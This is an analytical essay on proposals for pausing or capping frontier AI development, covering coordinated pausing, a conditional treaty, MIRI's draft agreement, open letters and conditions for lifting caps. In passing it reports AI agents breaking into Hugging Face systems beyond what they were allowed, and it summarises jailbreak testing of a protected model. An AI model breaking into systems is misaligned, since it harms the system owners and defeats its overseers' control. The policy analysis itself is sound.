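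The principle seems popular. In a survey of 51 experts cited by Alaga and Schuett, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous is harder. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work, but neither was obliged to stop because of what the other's models had done.

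Alaga and Schuett were not very worried that a pause by American companies would let Chinese ones catch up, because they expected pauses to be short and American export controls to limit the supply of chips. They also thought fear of their government's reaction gave Chinese companies less incentive to build frontier language models. That last reason is less convincing now, since Chinese models are only about seven months behind by the estimate Finke uses.

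### The problem of competition law

An agreement to pause might violate competition law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pause could fall under these bans because developers that agree to stop training also agree to delay better products. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence.

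As precautions, they suggest that each developer could make its own promise to pause without consulting the others, and that an auditor or regulator could relay the test results. They also say the developers should avoid sharing commercial secrets, restricting prices or output, or retaliating against companies that stay out.

But promises made without discussion would be less stable. In a repeated game, Alder keeps the halt because it expects Birch to respond to a breach, and this works only if each knows what the other counts as a breach. Green and Porter modelled how a cartel sustains this kind of restraint, so a competition authority might object to the halt, though it would be unlikely to object to the return to full competition.

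A government could solve this more easily than the companies, either by requiring the pause or by granting an exemption. Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance.

### A treaty that depends on a judgement of risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give the decision to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The United States and China would both have to join the treaty.

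A compute threshold would serve only to select which models are tested. Public institutes would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its developer's government would have to ensure that development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes choose the compute threshold. The earlier proposals they review set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would give the institutes far more models to test than they could handle.

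Deciding what counts as an "unacceptable" risk is more difficult. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. An institute with poor tests could easily be unable to conclude either. The treaty would need a rule for this case, which may be the usual one.

Researchers disagree about who should have to prove what. Righetti assumes that governments will need convincing evidence of danger before they act, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as in other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors, for example, is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe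 from AI, spread evenly over 25 years, would be about 42 in 10,000 a year, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a damaged reactor. But the AI figure is little more than an educated guess, whereas engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from how often its pumps and valves fail.

The pause applies only to the model that the institutes find dangerous. If they stop Alder's model, Birch can continue with a similar one until the institutes find that one dangerous too. Until then, only Alder would be held back, because its model was tested first. Coordinated pausing avoids this, but only by stopping Birch before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous.

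Secrecy may also prevent an institute from thoroughly testing models developed outside its own country. Each institute would then have to accept the others' results for foreign models. An American institute that cleared an American model might not convince China, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues propose no condition for ending a pause. Presumably the institutes could reverse their decision, but a developer would want to know what evidence would persuade them to.

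### Limits that do not wait for a trigger

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would not wait for a danger sign. They think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would therefore limit training from the start:

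- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

Within 120 days, states would also have to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, roughly the chip used in the earlier examples, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their nominal speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost five years to perform 10^24. The cluster limit therefore makes it impractical to break the training cap with unmonitored chips.

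The agreement would also restrict research, since better methods would otherwise make the cap less effective. Scher and colleagues worry especially about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual pace. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

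They give three reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a trigger could come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Waiting also lets chips spread to more places and gives states more time to build secret data centres.

The argument about chips is convincing, because every additional chip makes the first inventory harder. The argument from unpredictability is weaker support for any particular cap, because a limit chosen under the same uncertainty could be far too low or still too high. Scher and colleagues say that their numbers are guesses.

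The draft agreement may now be too weak by its proponents' own argument about existing models. It would stop further large-scale training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since rated Critical for cybersecurity, but would mostly leave people free to run it. If Astra is as capable as OpenAI believes, an agreement signed now would also need controls on use, or a rollback like those others proposed that month.

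The draft does contain a limited trigger. If inspectors see worrying abilities or behaviour in a run they are monitoring, the agreement's technical body may order a pause of that run or all runs like it. The head of the body may also change the compute thresholds immediately if a delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

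Another, far more dangerous trigger is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A state with such evidence may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military attacks on data centres. These are a last resort, and a council that initially consists of the United States and China reviews them afterwards. But the state taking them decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and since the council acts by consensus, either member could probably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat would deter cheating better than a vague one. But a false alarm under this trigger would do much more harm than a few months of unnecessary delay.

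The agreement has no expiry date and could last for decades. Its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions are:

- a field of alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue the aims people intend, with years of success behind it
- a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI

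A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips. It would therefore leave with less capacity than it had as a member, whereas withdrawing from a treaty normally restores a state's freedom of action. This would discourage withdrawal, although a state determined to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its data centres before leaving.

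Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead, expose secrets during inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that governments did not want such an agreement at the time of writing.

### Calls to slow down

Other people have called for limits without designing an agreement. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed. The call included no trigger for starting the prohibition, which would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

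On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They said society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and improve security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

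The open letter's signatories named no trigger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not say who would decide whether it was necessary. This vagueness probably helped the letter get so many signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called it the most important open letter in years.

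After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that developers might have to slow down to leave enough time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. He did not propose a trigger, but a government could base one on this idea, for example by delaying a model's release until hospitals and power companies had repaired the flaws the model could exploit.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. It called for evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, none of which is a trigger. The waiting period he later proposed comes closer to being one, because it would start whenever a company finished training a model, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

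In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is something that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The signatories left the choice of lines to governments but asked for robust enforcement. As of early December 2026, governments have published no such agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The unwritten understanding between the United States and China on military AI covers one plausible red line.

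The table compares the proposals and calls.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Baseline | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model shows a dangerous capability | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | All developers pause work on similar models | Models that are not similar | Models pass stricter tests |
| Conditional treaty | A model poses an unacceptable risk | Safety institutes | A state pauses that model | Models the institutes accept | No condition |
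| MIRI's agreement | None for the main caps | The United States and China | Large training runs stop | 10^24 FLOP, with existing models kept | Proof that alignment methods work, among other conditions |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | None | Not specified | Nobody develops superintelligence | Everything short of it | Scientific consensus and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Not specified | Governments prepare to slow development | None | None |

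### Act now, wait for a trigger, or accept no limits

Scher and colleagues would act now. Alaga and Schuett would wait for a trigger. Scholefield and colleagues would also wait, but would start audits and reporting before then. Others don't think an agreed slowdown is necessary. President Trump has refused to slow American AI, and the Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" it, but he did sign the voluntary White House Accord.

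Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run supports his view that companies can hold back on their own. But both companies chose when to stop and for how long, so their delays are weak evidence that every leading company would accept a long pause that hurt its business.

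There are also reasons to oppose limits. Better AI could speed up medical research and economic growth, and a cap would delay those benefits for everyone, including people who would never have been in danger. Governments may enforce restrictions badly or keep them after they are no longer needed. A country that complied while its rival cheated could lose a military advantage and struggle to regain it.

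The choice between waiting for a trigger and limiting development now depends partly on the initial risk and the trigger's reliability. Suppose unrestricted development has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts. If a trigger would give enough warning to prevent 80 per cent of those catastrophes, waiting for it would leave a 2 per cent risk. Immediate limits might leave 1 per cent, because someone could still cheat. The two sides would then disagree about whether reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies years of lost benefits. If the trigger would prevent only 30 per cent of catastrophes, the difference would be six points, and the case for acting now would be much stronger. Someone who thought the initial risk was 0.1 per cent would see little reason for either policy.

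Much therefore depends on whether danger will be visible in time. In 2026, OpenAI's tests revealed Astra's hacking abilities before its release, which suggests that a capability trigger can work. But OpenAI learned how its agents would behave at Hugging Face only after they had broken in. The evidence so far is better for triggers based on a model's capabilities than for those based on predictions of its behavior.

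The sides also disagree about how quickly governments could respond. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello. Months of negotiation after an alarm could be far too long if AI soon automates AI research, but there may be time to respond if progress remains limited by chips and experiments.

Verification is a reason both to sign an agreement now and to wait. Chips will be harder to find if governments wait, so an agreement signed today would start from a better inventory of them. However, many of the methods for checking how people use chips still need years of research, and the available methods might be better by 2029.

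The remaining disagreements are about how China and other rivals are likely to behave, how large the benefits delayed by a limit would be, and how hard alignment is. If researchers could solve alignment in a year, a short pause after an alarm might be enough. But Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short, and that relying on AI to do the research would be an irresponsible gamble.

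The employees' letter offers a partial compromise in which governments could register chips and train inspectors now, and impose a cap only after an alarm. This would greatly reduce the risk that chips spread beyond anyone's reach while governments wait, but it would not help if the alarm came too late.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

Any restriction also needs a way to end, and Finke treats this most systematically. He assumes a compute cap that the parties raise in stages, and judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even if companies try to meet it without becoming safer. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty a condition leaves to the parties and how well similar conditions have worked before. The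 table gives his grades.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
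| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but gives no numerical weights. Suppose low, medium and high ratings count as 1, 2 and 3, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order. Progress in preparedness then scores highest with 23 points, followed by an absence of incidents with 21. If all four criteria count equally, a fixed time limit scores highest. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much the parties care about accuracy compared with simplicity.

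A time limit is simple because nobody can dispute the date. But developers that expect the cap to end can spend its last years preparing to train as much as possible. Suppose a cap of 10^24 operations per training run began when developers could already use 10^26, and the chips available to them doubled each year. When the cap ended five years later, they could do a run 3,200 times larger than it had allowed. If the parties instead raised the cap tenfold every six months, developers would need four increases to reach that size, and testers could examine the new models after each one.

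An absence of incidents also seems a poor condition for lifting the cap. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, and a state that wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause more. More importantly, a safe record with models below the cap is little evidence that much stronger ones would be safe. Finke's high grade for verifiability is also generous, since he accepts that investigators may struggle to tell whether the AI or its user caused the harm.

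A single global AI project would reduce the pressure to race, but it would require unusually close cooperation between governments. If the cap could end only once a particular state took part, that state could keep the cap in place by refusing.

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. The parties could appoint an expert council to judge the progress, but they would have to decide what to ask it, such as whether ending the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Governments might not accept the council's answer, since they could care more about unemployment or be willing to take larger risks. A narrower question would be easier to answer but would cover less of the danger.

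One narrower test would be whether people can trick a model into giving harmful answers. Finke's example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Even without that result, 3,000 hours with no success would show with 95 per cent confidence only that attackers succeed less than about once in 1,000 hours. A widely used model could face 1,000 hours of attacks in a day.

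Finke also considers mathematical proofs that a model cannot cause certain harms, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. These would be much stronger evidence, but nobody knows whether researchers can produce either for a frontier model. He doesn't present any of these tests as sufficient by itself.

Finke would therefore let the parties settle the conditions later. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members began with research and agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would start with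 the cap instead, because AI moves too fast to leave unrestricted while experts study it.

This is a sensible way to avoid choosing a bad test today, but a deadlock favours the side that wants to train. A state that dislikes the cap can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and be free after five years. Under MIRI's agreement a deadlock has the opposite effect, because the restrictions continue until the United States and China agree to lift them. Some states might refuse to sign an agreement they could never end alone. A compromise would make the two-year extension automatic unless most parties voted against it.

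Finke based his four months' notice for withdrawal on how quickly an outsider could build a frontier data centre. The fastest construction so far took four months, although the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site will take 12. In a study he cites, about 72 per cent of 86 international agreements require more than four months' notice.

Even so, the notice period may be too long. Suppose the outsider needs four months to build and the signatories take two months to notice. If they then give four months' notice, they will be free to start training two months after the outsider does. To start at the same time, they would need a notice period of no more than two months, or a way to track the outsider's chips before construction begins. Finke acknowledges that his figure assumes both that the signatories can't reliably track chips and that construction won't get faster.
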